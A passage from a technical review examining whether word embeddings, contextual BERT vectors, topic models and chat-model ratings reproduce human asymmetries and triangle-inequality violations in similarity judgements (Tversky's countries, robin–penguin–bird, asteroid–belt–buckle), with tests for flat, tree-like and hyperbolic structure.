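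The violations show that at least one of the assumptions is false, but it may not be the triangle inequality. Suppose that each of three sizes and three shades has its own coordinate, which is 1 for circles with that value and 0 for the others. By Euclidean distance, circles that differ in one attribute are $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ apart, and circles that differ in both are 2 apart. Both legs through the corner are shorter than both legs through the centre, so the corner inequality fails, even though the circles are fixed points and Euclidean distance is a metric. The assumption that fails here is that distances along an attribute add up, since "small" is as far from "medium" as from "large". The 1982 result is therefore a serious problem for a map with one axis for size and one for shade, but much less of a problem for an embedding with hundreds of coordinates.

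### When a category name joins its members

In *Nearest Neighbor Analysis of Psychological Spaces*, Tversky and Hutchinson (1986) asked how many items can have the same nearest neighbour. This question is closer to the case of robin, penguin and bird, and its answer again depends only on the order of the distances.

In a Euclidean space of a given dimension, only a limited number of points can share a nearest neighbour. If "bird" is the nearest neighbour of both "robin" and "penguin", then the side from "robin" to "penguin" is the longest in their triangle, or tied for longest, so the angle opposite it, at "bird", is at least 60°. *Maximizing the Maximum Degree* (2024) credits this observation to Eppstein, Paterson and Yao. On a flat map, a point can therefore be the nearest neighbour of at most six others, or five if there are no ties. In three dimensions the limit is twelve. So a flat map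 can't show a category name as the nearest neighbour of twenty members.

Centrality measures how far a set of items goes in this direction. Let $N_i$ be the number of items whose nearest neighbour is item $i$. The average of $N_i$ is always 1, since every item has one nearest neighbour (leaving ties aside). Centrality is the average of the squares,

$$C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}N_i^2,$$

which is large when a few items are the nearest neighbours of many others.

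Reciprocity is the extent to which items are each other's nearest neighbours. For each item $i$, $R_i$ is the rank of $i$ on its nearest neighbour's own list of neighbours, with 1 for the closest. $R$ is the average of these ranks. It equals 1 when all nearest neighbours are mutual, so a high value means little reciprocity.

If a category has twenty members and its name is the nearest neighbour of each, centrality is $(20^2+1^2)/21\approx19.1$. The members take ranks 1 to 20 on the name's list of neighbours, and the name ranks first on the list of its own nearest neighbour, so $R=(210+1)/21\approx10.0$.

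Random arrangements have much lower centrality. For points scattered independently on a line, each of the two points beside a given point has about a one-in-two chance of having that point as its nearest neighbour. $N_i$ is therefore 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of about ¼, ½ and ¼, and the expected centrality is 1.5. If each of 21 items were instead assigned a "nearest neighbour" at random from the other 20, the expected value would be 1.95. In *Nearest neighbor analysis of point processes*, Tversky, Rinott and Newman calculate the expected centrality for several spatial and non-spatial random processes, and propose the measure as a check on maps made from similarity data.

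Tversky and Hutchinson ran this check on 100 data sets. Most of the perceptual sets stayed within the limit for points sampled at random from a continuous distribution in Euclidean space, which is much stricter than the limit from angles alone. Many of the conceptual sets exceeded that limit. The worst misfits were semantic sets that included a focal item, such as the category name.

The main illustration used ratings of how closely twenty common fruits were related to one another and to the word "fruit", which was the nearest neighbour of most of them. Removing the word removes this dominant item, and each of those fruits then has another fruit as its nearest neighbour. When the word is included, a flat map must show the wrong nearest neighbour for many fruits, because at most five or six can have "fruit" as their nearest neighbour on such a map.

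Tversky and Hutchinson took such results as a reason to prefer trees for some domains. *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* reports that, in their study, tree-like models did better than low-dimensional spaces for furniture and musical instruments but not for lights, shapes and tones. The simplest such tree is a star, with the name at the centre and each member at the end of its own branch. If every branch has length 1, the name is 1 from each member and the members are 2 apart, no matter how many there are. *Food, mammals, & countries*, which fits spatial dimensions to people's similarity ratings, mentions, as a compromise, hybrid models that combine continuous dimensions with overlapping features.

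The distances in the star obey the triangle inequality, with equality. The fruit data are thus evidence against a low-dimensional Euclidean space, but they are compatible with some other metrics. They can also be compatible with a Euclidean space that has enough dimensions. Twenty equidistant fruits fit in nineteen dimensions, and a name at their mean is only 0.69 times as far from each fruit as the fruits are from one another, so it is the nearest neighbour of all twenty. Word embeddings usually have far more than nineteen dimensions, so the fruit data do not rule them out. In such spaces, some points also become hubs for reasons unrelated to categories.

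### Replies that keep the space

The crudest way to deal with asymmetry is to average the two values for each pair. Rodgers and Thompson, in *Seriation and Multidimensional Scaling*, note that Tversky and Hutchinson did this themselves with 39 asymmetric tables. Other researchers still represented items as points but added something to the distances between them.

Krumhansl (1978) added density. In her model the dissimilarity of $x$ to $y$ is

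$$d'(x,y)=d(x,y)+\alpha\,\delta(x)+\beta\,\delta(y),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the points and $\delta$ measures how crowded the space is around each one. Two objects in a crowded region seem less alike than two equally distant objects in an empty one, presumably because people make finer distinctions where there is more to distinguish. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ (they are separate from the weights in Tversky's formula), so do the two directions of comparison.

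This accounts for asymmetry but not for the example of Jamaica, Cuba and Russia. As long as the added terms aren't negative, they lengthen the detour through Cuba at least as much as the direct route, so if the original distances obey the triangle inequality, the new ones do too. Density is also a poor explanation of why "fruit" is so close to everything, because a name in the middle of its members would be in a crowded region, and the model would move it further from them.

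Bias terms are more flexible, because each item gets its own number, which needn't depend on its surroundings. Rodgers and Thompson list several versions, including Holman's bias function and the additive constants of Weeks and Bentler. One reason to use them is that some words come to mind more easily than others. People who hear "leopard" answer "tiger" more often than the reverse, and "tiger" is the more common word. Tversky accepted that this could matter when people produce their own response, but found the explanation less convincing when they choose from a set of options.

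A simple bias model is $d'(x,y)=\|x-y\|+b_x+b_y$. Scatter twenty fruits anywhere on a disc of radius 1, put "fruit" at the centre, and give each fruit a bias of 1 and the name a bias of 0. The name is at most 2 from every fruit, while any two fruits are more than 2 apart. "Fruit" is now the nearest neighbour of all twenty on a flat map, at the cost of one extra number per item. (This version is symmetric. To get asymmetry, an item needs one bias as the subject of a comparison and another as its referent.)

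The same formula can also violate the triangle inequality, but only if the middle item has a negative bias. Whether a bias is negative depends on the zero point of the dissimilarity scale, because adding the same amount to every bias adds a constant to every dissimilarity.

The advantage that the dot product gives to long vectors is itself a kind of bias term. Expanding the squared distance gives

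$$x\cdot y=\tfrac12\left(\|x\|^2+\|y\|^2-\|x-y\|^2\right),$$

so the dot product is a squared distance with the sign reversed, plus a bonus for each vector's length.

The third reply is that people compare different pairs on different aspects. Jamaica and Cuba make them think of geography, while Cuba and Russia make them think of politics. Suppose that on geography alone the dissimilarities are 0 for Jamaica and Cuba, 1 for Cuba and Russia, and 1 for Jamaica and Russia, and that on politics alone they are 1, 0 and 1. Each set obeys the triangle inequality. But if people judge each pair on whichever aspect makes it look more alike, the dissimilarities are 0, 0 and 1, which violate the inequality. Tversky would have had little reason to object to this idea, because in his account people also select a limited list of relevant features for each task.

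Aerts and colleagues model similarity judgements in a vector space where each word has one vector and each pair of words has a "point of view", a further vector $p$. The judged similarity of $u$ and $v$ depends on the angle between $u-p$ and $v-p$, which is the angle between the two words as seen from $p$. When the judged similarities are converted to angles, "night" and "day" are 30.3° apart, "day" and "year" 51.1°, and "night" and "year" 83.3°. The first two angles add up to only 81.4°, so no three vectors can have all three angles. A very small shift in the point of view for "night" and "year" can account for the difference. The difference is larger for "school", "university" and "court". The angles from "school" to "university" and from "university" to "court" add up to 76.1°, but "school" and "court" are 85.6° apart.

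The explanation is plausible for these words. Next to "night", "day" means the hours of light, and next to "year" it means a unit of the calendar. But the model is too flexible. Even if $p$ is no longer than the word vectors, a suitable choice can give any angle from half the original up to 180°, and Aerts and colleagues have no rule for finding $p$ in advance. They admit that their derivation of the model was essentially ad hoc. They say a real test would be to work out each point of view without using any human similarity ratings, and then predict which triples of words will lead people to give judgements that violate the triangle inequality.

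## Whether embeddings reproduce human violations of the triangle inequality

Similarity ratings take a long time to collect, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of words. Researchers comparing people with embeddings on a large scale used free association instead, in which a person reads a cue word and writes the first word that comes to mind. Most of them used norms that Douglas Nelson and colleagues collected from more than 6,000 people, with about 150 answers for each of some 5,000 cues. The share of people who answer $w_2$ to the cue $w_1$ estimates the probability $P(w_2\mid w_1)$.

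### Asteroid, belt and buckle

In *Topics in Semantic Representation* (2007), Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum used these norms to compare two ways of learning word meanings from the same 37,651 passages of school and college reading. Latent semantic analysis (LSA) starts from a table of how often each word occurs in each passage and compresses the table, so that every word becomes a vector of a few hundred numbers. A topic model learns up to 1,700 topics, each of which is a list of probabilities for all the words, and treats every passage as a mixture of topics. To predict an answer, it combines the probability of each topic $z$ given the cue with the probability of the answer given that topic:

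$$P(w_2\mid w_1)=\sum_z P(w_2\mid z)\,P(z\mid w_1).$$

The topic model predicted people's answers somewhat better than LSA did. Among 4,470 candidates, the most common human answer had a median rank of 18 in the topic model's predictions and 31 in LSA's.

People associate "asteroid" strongly with "belt" and "belt" strongly with "buckle", but they associate "asteroid" only weakly with "buckle". *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation* (Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths, 2017) describes how Griffiths and colleagues looked for such triples in their 2007 paper. They selected triples in which $P(w_2\mid w_1)$ and $P(w_3\mid w_2)$ both exceeded a threshold and plotted $P(w_3\mid w_1)$. Even at high thresholds, many of the plotted probabilities were very small.

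A topic model can reproduce violations of the triangle inequality. Suppose there are two equally common topics, astronomy and clothing. "Asteroid" occurs only in astronomy, "buckle" makes up a tenth of clothing and occurs nowhere else, and "belt" makes up a tenth of each. Given "asteroid", the model predicts "belt" with probability 0.1. Given "belt", both topics are equally likely, so it predicts "buckle" with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Given "asteroid", it never predicts "buckle". Griffiths and colleagues argued that LSA can't reproduce these violations with cosines, because a cosine depends on an angle and angles obey the triangle inequality.

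### A rule for choosing an answer

Jones, Gruenenfelder and Recchia (2011), in *In Defense of Spatial Models of Lexical Semantics*, replied that free association doesn't measure similarity directly. A person has to pick one answer from many candidates, so a model of the task needs a rule for picking as well as a space. They used a simple form of Luce's choice rule, in which a target's probability is its share of the total similarity:

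$$P(t\mid c)=\frac{\cos(c,t)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos(c,w_i)},$$

where $w_1,\dots,w_k$ are the $k$ words most similar to the cue $c$.

The numerator is the same in both directions, but the denominator isn't. In one of their spaces, "baby" is the 22nd most similar word to "stork", while "stork" is only the 9,279th most similar word to "baby". "Stork" has much more competition as an answer to "baby" than "baby" has as an answer to "stork". In general, if $S(w)$ is the total similarity between $w$ and its $k$ nearest words, then

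$$\frac{P(t\mid c)}{P(c\mid t)}=\frac{S(t)}{S(c)},$$

so the rule predicts that the more likely answer is the word in the more crowded region.

Jones and colleagues tested this on 38,740 pairs for which people gave one word in response to the other at least ten times as often as the reverse. With LSA, the rule predicted the direction no better than chance. With two simpler spaces, one based only on how many documents two words share, it did about as well as the topic model. But always guessing that the more common word was the response did about as well without using any space.

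The rule reproduced another feature of the norms. If every two words that people associate are linked, a few words have very many links, much as "fruit" was the nearest neighbour of most of the fruits in Tversky and Hutchinson's ratings. The number of words with $m$ links falls off roughly as $m^{-2.25}$. One of the simple spaces with the choice rule gave an exponent of 2.22, but LSA with the same rule gave 3.96.

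Jones and colleagues state that the rule can produce violations of the triangle inequality, but they give no figures. For example, in an invented vocabulary of three words, "asteroid", "belt" and "buckle" could lie at 0°, 45° and 90° in a plane. The cosine between "asteroid" and "buckle" is 0, so "asteroid" produces "belt" with probability 1 and "buckle" with probability 0. "Belt" is equally close to both other words, so it produces "buckle" half the time. These probabilities match the human pattern, yet the three angles satisfy the inequality, since 45° + 45° = 90°.

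But the raw cosines in this example are 0.71 for asteroid and belt, 0.71 for belt and buckle, and 0 for asteroid and buckle, which matches the human pattern without a choice rule. Like the lion, the cat and the household pet, these three words violate transitivity but not the triangle inequality. A symmetric measure like cosine needs a choice rule to produce asymmetric answers, but it doesn't need one here.

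Jones and colleagues similarly argue that association data can't test the triangle inequality. They also object to the use of zeros. With 150 people per cue, an answer that one person in 500 would give has about a 74% chance of not appearing, so many different degrees of weak association are recorded as zero. When they kept only the 80,212 triples in which all three associations appear in the norms, the median third probability did rise with the threshold (correlation 0.42). However, this selection excludes every triple whose third association is missing, including the ones that prompted the argument.

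*In defense of spatial models of semantic representation* (Jones, Gruenenfelder and Recchia, 2018), the later journal version, states the position concisely: "cosine is not what people do with a memory representation". This seems right but incomplete. If the choice rule can produce asymmetric answers from a symmetric space, those answers neither refute nor support the space. This kind of defence also needs evidence that a particular rule works on a particular space.

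### Word2vec and GloVe

Nematzadeh and colleagues repeated the 2007 tests on word2vec and GloVe. They left cosine out of the test on triples because it "cannot produce the pattern", but by Schubert's bound two cosines of 0.7 are compatible with a third of 0, so it would have been worth checking. Instead they converted dot products into probabilities:

$$P(w_2\mid w_1)=\frac{\exp(w_2\cdot w_1)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j\cdot w_1)}.$$

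This is again a form of Luce's rule, with the exponential of the dot product in place of the cosine. The thresholds were chosen so that each model supplied about as many pairs as the norms did. Even at high thresholds, the topic model gave many third probabilities close to zero, as people do. So did a plain table of how often words occur together, unsurprisingly, since most pairs of words rarely or never occur together. Word2vec and GloVe gave no third probabilities that small at high thresholds.

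That result is a problem for the choice-rule defence, because a choice rule applied to trained vectors failed to reproduce what people do. The formula itself allows the human pattern, since a long vector for "belt" can have large dot products with two vectors at right angles to each other. The failure therefore comes from the vectors that word2vec and GloVe learned. The published histograms use vectors trained on only about 8 million words, whereas the ready-made word2vec vectors that Nematzadeh and colleagues used elsewhere in the paper were trained on 100 billion.

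More text did help with asymmetry, at least for GloVe. The correlation between its asymmetries and people's rose from 0.32 with the small collection to 0.48 with about 6 billion words, close to the topic model's 0.49. Word2vec's correlation never rose above 0.20.

### Nurses, mothers and frogs

The human judgements about nurse and patient, mother and baby, and frog and tadpole come from *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017), which tests the parallelogram model. This model represents the relation between two words as the difference between their vectors. Under this model, "nurse is to patient as mother is to baby" should be a good analogy if the vector from "nurse" to "patient" is similar to the vector from "mother" to "baby".

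Chen and colleagues built twelve sets of three word pairs in which the middle pair shares one relation with the first pair and a different one with the last. For example, a nurse cares for a patient as a mother cares for a baby, and a mother is the parent of a baby as a frog is the parent of a tadpole. Sixty people rated the analogies from 1 to 7, with 20 ratings for each. The two kinds of analogy that used the middle pair had mean ratings of 5.44 and 5.43, but those between the first and last pairs averaged 2.99. In word2vec and GloVe, the cosines between the pairs' difference vectors did not differ significantly among the three kinds of analogy.

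Chen and colleagues concluded that people's judgements violate the triangle inequality and that better embeddings can't solve the problem. Both conclusions are too strong. If distance is calculated as 7 minus the rating, the mean distances are 1.56, 1.57 and 4.01, and the inequality fails. If it is calculated as 8 minus the rating, they are 2.56, 2.57 and 5.01, and the inequality holds, because 2.56 + 2.57 = 5.13.

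Better embeddings could rank the analogies exactly as people do, for example with three difference vectors at 0°, 40° and 80°. Word2vec and GloVe didn't separate the good analogies from the bad ones in these twelve sets because they fit the data poorly, not because vectors can't represent the human ranking. Twelve sets are also too few to rule out a modest difference.

Chen and colleagues' evidence against symmetry is more of a problem for the parallelogram model, because the cosine between two fixed difference vectors is the same in either order. In a separate experiment, they showed people 500 comparisons in both orders, and the ratings differed significantly for 77 of them, where chance would give about 25. People rated "angry : smile" followed by "exhausted : run" at 4.76, and the reverse order at 2.36. In the first order, one can think of an angry person not wanting to smile and an exhausted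 person not wanting to run. In the reverse order, people may start from the idea that running exhausts a person, which doesn't fit the second pair because smiling doesn't make people angry.

In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) have since found some evidence for the parallelogram model. They asked six language models to complete 846 analogies that people had already completed, and other people rated many of the answers. Five of the six models got higher average ratings than people did, though by at most 0.18 points on a 7-point scale. The better-rated answers tended to lie closer to the fourth corner of the parallelogram in GloVe's space.

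Liu and colleagues also describe a word pair with two relations, since a diary is written by a person and may be about a person. Asked to complete "diary is to person as biography is to ...", people answered "author" and the language models answered "subject". GloVe has only one difference vector for "diary" and "person", so it must use that vector for both relations. This ambiguity is like that of "mother" and "baby", but the study didn't test the triangle inequality.

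### BERT, with a new vector in every pair

In 2020 Rodriguez and Merlo reported that contextual embeddings from BERT, unlike static ones, violate the triangle inequality as people do. They took 12,664 triples of nouns from Nelson's word-association norms in which people give $w_2$ as an answer to $w_1$ and $w_3$ as an answer to $w_2$, but not the reverse. Only 263 of these triples (2.1%) also have $w_3$ as an answer to $w_1$. They called these transitive and counted the other 12,401 as violations of the triangle inequality.

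They then placed each pair of words in its own sentence, such as "asteroid is similar to belt", and computed the cosine between BERT's vectors for the two words in that sentence. They counted BERT as violating the inequality too if the cosines for the first two pairs were above a chosen cut-off and the cosine for the third was below it. At high cut-offs, BERT matched the human violations in a large share of cases.

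With a suitable cut-off, almost any three vectors can count as a violation. If the cut-off is 0.70, cosines of 0.71, 0.71 and 0.69 would count, although the angles are about 45°, 45° and 46°. The high agreement with people is also easy to get. A program that answered "violation" every time would catch every human violation and be right about 97.9% of the triples. A higher cut-off presumably makes BERT behave more like that program, because fewer third pairs can exceed it.

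The more basic problem, as with "mouse" in sentences about cheese and computers, is that a word's vector changes from sentence to sentence. "Asteroid", "belt" and "buckle" have six vectors across the three sentences, and this test leaves out how far each word's vector moved between them. Like any vectors, these six follow the usual rules of geometry, although Rodriguez and Merlo suggest that contextual embeddings no longer do.

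In a separate test, they used BERT's input table, which has one fixed vector per word, and looked at 18,571 pairs in which people give the target as a response to the cue but never the cue as a response to the target. Under the choice rule, the target should be in a more crowded region than the cue. But the target had more neighbours with a cosine of at least 0.2 in only 26.58% of the pairs. Counting neighbours is cruder than adding up their similarities, as the rule does, but the result suggests that the rule would predict the wrong direction for most pairs with these vectors.

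Rodriguez and Merlo also found that the input table predicts associations well. After they merged different forms of the same word, the most common human answer had a median rank of 3. They compare this with a median rank of 50.5 for the 2007 topic model, but in the original paper that figure is for raw co-occurrence counts, and the topic model's median rank is 18.

When Tversky and Gati's comparison of 21 pairs of countries was repeated using sentences, the cosine was at least as high with the less prominent country first in 16 pairs for "is similar to", 14 for "is roughly" and 12 for "is essentially". If each pair were a coin toss, a count of 16 or more would occur about once in 75 attempts, 14 or more about once in 11, and 12 or more about once in three. The effect is in the same direction as in people but depends a good deal on the wording.

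### Category names and their members in BERT

Rodriguez and Merlo also tested category names, using 573 pairs of nouns such as "dog" and "animal" and 79 pairs of verbs such as "dancing" and "moving". In sentences with "is similar to", the mean cosine was 0.452 with the category name first and 0.443 with the member first. The other two wordings gave differences of 0.008 and 0.007. All three differences are statistically significant but tiny. The first is the difference between angles of about 63.1° and 63.7°.

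Rodriguez and Merlo found the direction counterintuitive, since "a dog is similar to an animal" sounds more natural to them than "an animal is similar to a dog". They had no human ratings of these sentences to compare the direction with. Tversky's contrast model gave the same direction for "bird" and "robin".

This test measures whether the order of the two words matters. It doesn't compare two members of one category, so it gives no evidence on whether "robin" and "penguin" are both near "bird" but far apart. The averages suggest that a violation by cosine distance would be unusual. If two members each have a cosine of 0.45 with the category name, the inequality fails only if the cosine between them is below −0.10. By angle, two members that are each 63° from the category name can be as much as 126° apart without violating it.

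### Concepts as sets of vectors

Another way to get asymmetry is to give each concept a set of vectors instead of one. Kaushik and Thompson (2024), in *Modelling metric violations in (geometric) conceptual spaces*, had ChatGPT 3.5 write 50 short phrases about each of many countries and used BERT to turn each phrase into a vector. A country is then a cloud of 50 points. To measure the distance from $X$ to $Y$, they find the nearest point of $Y$ to each point of $X$ and take the largest of these gaps:

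$$h(X,Y)=\max_{x\in X}\ \min_{y\in Y}\ d(x,y).$$

This is a one-way version of the Hausdorff distance. It is small when everything in $X$ has something similar in $Y$, even if much of $Y$ resembles nothing in $X$.

For example, suppose each concept is a set of points on a line. "Robin" is the points 0 and 1, "penguin" is 5 and 6, and "bird" is 0, 1, 3, 5 and 6.

| From | To "robin" | To "penguin" | To "bird" |
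|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| penguin | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| bird | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The triangle inequality holds here, even though the distance from each member to "bird" is 0 and the members are at distance 5 from each other. Going from "robin" to "penguin" through "bird" means adding the distance from "robin" to "bird", which is 0, to the distance from "bird" to "penguin", which is 5. The total equals the direct distance.

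The same holds for any finite sets, provided that the underlying distance $d$ is a metric. Take any point $x$ in $X$. Its nearest point $y$ in $Y$ is at most $h(X,Y)$ away. The nearest point $z$ in $Z$ to that $y$ is at most $h(Y,Z)$ further on. By the ordinary triangle inequality,

$$d(x,z)\le d(x,y)+d(y,z)\le h(X,Y)+h(Y,Z).$$

Every point of $X$ lies within $h(X,Y)+h(Y,Z)$ of some point of $Z$, so $h(X,Z)\le h(X,Y)+h(Y,Z)$. The measure is not symmetric, but it satisfies the triangle inequality. A researcher could still produce a violation by using a different measure, the smaller of the two directed distances for each pair, which gives 0, 0 and 5 in the example.

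Kaushik and Thompson illustrate the asymmetry with dogs and animals. They assume that the features of "animal" contain those of "dog", and state that the distance from "dog" to "animal" is positive while the distance from "animal" to "dog" is 0. Their formula gives the opposite. If every point of "dog" is also a point of "animal", then $h(\text{dog},\text{animal})=0$, and the distance from "animal" to "dog" is positive as long as some point of "animal" isn't in "dog". (They apply the formula correctly to subsets later in the paper.)

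The published direction would be right if the sets contained descriptions, because a dog has all the features of an animal and some more. For phrases such as "has four legs", it might be better to assume that they do. Anyone using the measure on categories has to decide whether a general concept has the larger set, because it covers more things, or the smaller set, because fewer descriptions apply to all of those things.

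There is a second reversal in their test of the triangle inequality. If similarity is $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is a distance, the inequality becomes

$$\text{sim}(x,y)\,\text{sim}(y,z)\le\text{sim}(x,z).$$

Kaushik and Thompson derive this correctly, but in their results they count a triple as a violation when the left-hand side is less than or equal to the right-hand side, which is when the inequality holds.

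Kaushik and Thompson converted 198 people's ratings of pairs of countries to standard scores and then to values between 0 and 1. These values aren't exponentials of distances, so whether a human triple satisfies the product rule depends on the conversion. The researchers then calculated the difference between the two sides of the rule in the human data and correlated it with the same difference in each model. The correlation was 0.446 for their model, 0.433 for the softmax probabilities of Nematzadeh and colleagues, and 0.351 for single BERT vectors. The reversed sign doesn't affect these correlations. A set of phrases therefore predicts the human differences a little better than one vector per country does, and hardly better than the softmax rule.

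### Putting Tversky's questions to language models

Researchers can also ask a chat model to rate similarity directly, without using its embeddings. In *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave Tversky and Gati's 21 pairs of countries to eight models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama. The models rated each pair from 0 to 20 in both orders. Each model was tested with three wordings of the prompt and four temperatures (a setting that controls how random the answers are), for a total of 96 combinations.

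Uprety and colleagues counted a result as human-like only if it met two conditions. The model had to give significantly higher ratings when the less prominent country came first, and this difference had to disappear when both orders appeared in the same prompt, since a person who saw both would presumably rate them the same. They report that 9 of the 96 combinations met both conditions, although their table lists only 8. GPT-4 met them with the original wording at one temperature, and the smaller Llama 3 model met them with another wording at two temperatures.

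A one-sided test at the 5% level would give about five significant results in 96 even if order never mattered. The combinations also aren't independent, so 8 or 9 significant results are weak evidence of a human-like bias. The models' training text presumably includes descriptions of the original experiment. Ratings in a chat needn't match the distances between a model's hidden states, so even a strong effect in the ratings wouldn't show that the embeddings have it.

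The prompts were about pairs of countries, so they can test symmetry but not the triangle inequality. To test the inequality, a researcher would need all three similarities among words such as "robin", "penguin" and "bird", and would again need a reason for choosing a zero point on the scale. A web search in October 2026 found no study that tests the triangle inequality on category names and their members in a current model, by prompts or by embeddings, though a more thorough search might find one.

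## Tests for the shape of a category and its name

The triangle inequality applies to three points at a time, and any three distances that satisfy it fit a triangle on flat paper. Satisfying it therefore doesn't show whether the distances come from a flat space, a curved space or a tree. Telling these apart usually takes at least four points, such as a category name and three members.

### A star that doesn't fit in flat space

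In the star described earlier, "bird" is at distance 1 from "robin", "penguin" and "ostrich", which are each 2 away from one another (illustrative numbers). These distances obey the triangle inequality, but they can't all hold in flat space, however many dimensions it has. The route from "robin" to "penguin" through "bird" is as long as the direct one, so "bird" must be exactly halfway between them. For the same reason, it must be halfway between "robin" and "ostrich". That would put "penguin" and "ostrich" at the same point, although they should be 2 apart.

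There is a general test that works for any number of points. Take "bird" as the origin, and recover the inner products of the members from the distances:

$$x_i\cdot x_j=\tfrac12\left(d_{0i}^2+d_{0j}^2-d_{ij}^2\right),$$

where $d_{0i}$ is the distance from the name to member $i$. For a member with itself this gives 1. For two different members it gives $\tfrac12(1+1-4)=-1$. The matrix is

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&-1\\-1&1&-1\\-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

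and its eigenvalues are 2, 2 and −1. The last belongs to the direction (1, 1, 1), which corresponds to adding up the three members. If they were real vectors, the squared length of their sum would be the total of all nine entries, which is −3. No real vector has a negative squared length.

*Six mathematical gems from the history of Distance Geometry* (2015) presents Schoenberg's theorem that distances fit in some Euclidean space exactly when this matrix has no negative eigenvalue. If no point is a natural origin, *Euclidean Distance Matrices* (2015) gives an equivalent test with the average of all the points as the origin.

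Schoenberg also found a test for angles, which *The entrywise calculus and dimension-free positivity preservers* (2025) states. Angles of at most 180° fit on a sphere exactly when the matrix of their cosines has no negative eigenvalue. Three members that are each 40° from "bird" therefore can't all be 80° from each other, even though any three of these four points could have the required angles. If the three members are equally far apart, the angle between each pair is at most about 68°.

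Euclidean distances between a model's vectors always pass the flat-space test, for the same reason that they pass the triangle inequality. The test is useful for numbers from other sources, such as human ratings or counts of how often a model confuses two things. It also needs a trustworthy numerical scale, because taking the square root of every distance can change the result. In the star, this gives distances of 1 and $\sqrt2$, which fit in flat space with the three members at right angles to each other as seen from "bird".

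Cosine distance causes the opposite confusion. In the earlier idealised category, twenty members had a cosine of 0.8 with each other, and their mean had a cosine of 0.9 with each. The cosine distances are therefore 0.2 and 0.1, which form a perfect star. The vectors lie in flat space, but a researcher who entered their cosine distances into Schoenberg's test for flat space would conclude that no flat space could hold them.

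### How far apart the members can be

A star with three members fails in flat space, but how close to a star can flat space get? Let the members be $x_1,\dots,x_n$, with mean $m$, and put the name at any point $c$. Two identities give the answer:

$$\sum_i\|x_i-c\|^2=\sum_i\|x_i-m\|^2+n\|m-c\|^2,$$

$$\sum_{i<j}\|x_i-x_j\|^2=n\sum_i\|x_i-m\|^2 .$$

Write $A$ for the mean squared distance from the name to a member, and $B$ for the mean squared distance between two different members. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of members, so the identities combine to

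$$B=\frac{2n}{n-1}\left(A-\|m-c\|^2\right)\le\frac{2n}{n-1}\,A .$$

Suppose a category's $n$ members are all the same distance from its name, and every pair of members is the same distance apart. Then the distance between two members is at most $\sqrt{2n/(n-1)}$ times the distance from a member to the name.

| Members | Largest ratio in flat space | Largest ratio under the triangle inequality alone |
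|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.49 | 2 |
| 20 | 1.45 | 2 |
| no limit on number | 1.41 | 2 |

Flat space limits how near a name can be to members that are far from each other, but looking at only two members doesn't reveal this limit. Twenty birds, for example, can be at most 1.45 times as far from each other as from "bird".

The formula also shows that $B$ is largest when the name is at the mean, however the members are arranged. A researcher who uses the average of ten bird vectors as the category's vector will therefore get a ratio of 1.49 (taking root mean squares), even if the ten vectors are random numbers. The ratio is informative only when the name has its own vector, in which case it measures how far the name is from the mean.

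### Strict hierarchies and trees

In a strict hierarchy, concepts are the endpoints of a branching diagram, and the distance between two concepts depends on how far up their branches meet. *Extended Similarity Trees* (Corter and Tversky, 1986) gives the three-point test for this structure, which requires that the two larger distances among any three concepts be equal. Mathematicians call distances that pass this test ultrametric.

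In a strict hierarchy, if "robin" and "sparrow" belong to a cluster that excludes "penguin", both must be exactly the same distance from "penguin". If "bird" is within distance 1 of two members, those members must also be within distance 1 of each other. A star with "bird" at the centre fails this test because "robin" and "penguin" are each at distance 1 from "bird" but at distance 2 from each other. A name that is expected to be near members that are far apart therefore can't be another endpoint of a strict hierarchy, where the category is the point at which its members' branches meet.

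An additive tree is less strict. Its branches can have any length, and the distance between two concepts is the length of the path between them. The four-point test compares three sums:

$$d(x,y)+d(u,v),\qquad d(x,u)+d(y,v),\qquad d(x,v)+d(y,u).$$

The distances fit a tree exactly when, for every four points, the two largest sums are equal.

In an invented example, "robin" and "sparrow" hang from one junction on branches of length 1, and "gull" and "penguin" hang from another on branches of length 1 and 3. "Penguin" has the longer branch because penguins are atypical birds. The junctions are 2 apart. "Robin" and "sparrow" are then 2 apart and "gull" and "penguin" are 4 apart, for a sum of 6. The other two ways of pairing the words both give sums of 10, so the four-point test succeeds. The three-point test fails because the distances among "robin", "gull" and "penguin" are 4, 4 and 6, and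 the two largest are not equal.

Adding a constant to all the distances raises all three sums by the same amount, so it can't change the result. That removes the problem of the missing zero point, which made the triangle inequality hard to test on human ratings. Stretching the scale unevenly, for example by squaring the distances, can still change the result.

The star passes the four-point test with all three sums equal to 3. Four points that are all the same distance apart also pass with three equal sums. Corter (1998), in *An Efficient Metric Combinatorial Algorithm for Fitting Additive Trees*, calls this case a "bush", in which every branch grows from one junction. A pass may therefore show only that the points are all equally far apart.

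Trees also can't represent categories that cross. Corter and Tversky had 39 people rate the similarity of nine drawn faces, which combined three head shapes with three expressions. The best additive tree grouped the faces by head shape, so it couldn't represent the similarity between smiling faces with different head shapes, and it accounted for 58% of the variance. A two-dimensional map accounted for 56%, and a four-dimensional map for 99%. Corter and Tversky also reached 99% with a tree to which they added features shared across branches.

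When other people had to learn a name for each face, their mistakes depended more on expression than on shape. The ratings and the mistakes correlated at only 0.61. A tree that fits one measure of closeness may therefore group the same items wrongly for another.

### What hyperbolic space allows

Hyperbolic space is a curved space in which the volume around a point grows exponentially with distance. It satisfies the triangle inequality, but it can approximate the distances in a star much more closely than flat space can.

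If twenty members lie at equal angles around a name in a hyperbolic plane of curvature −1, each at distance 20 from the name, then even neighbouring members are about 36.3 apart, or 1.81 times as far from each other as from the name. In a flat plane, this ratio would be only 0.31 for neighbours. In a flat space of any dimension, the ratio cannot exceed 1.45 for all pairs of twenty members equally far from the name. *Learning Structured Representations with Hyperbolic Embeddings* (2024) describes the limiting case, in which triangles turn into stars as the curvature becomes stronger.

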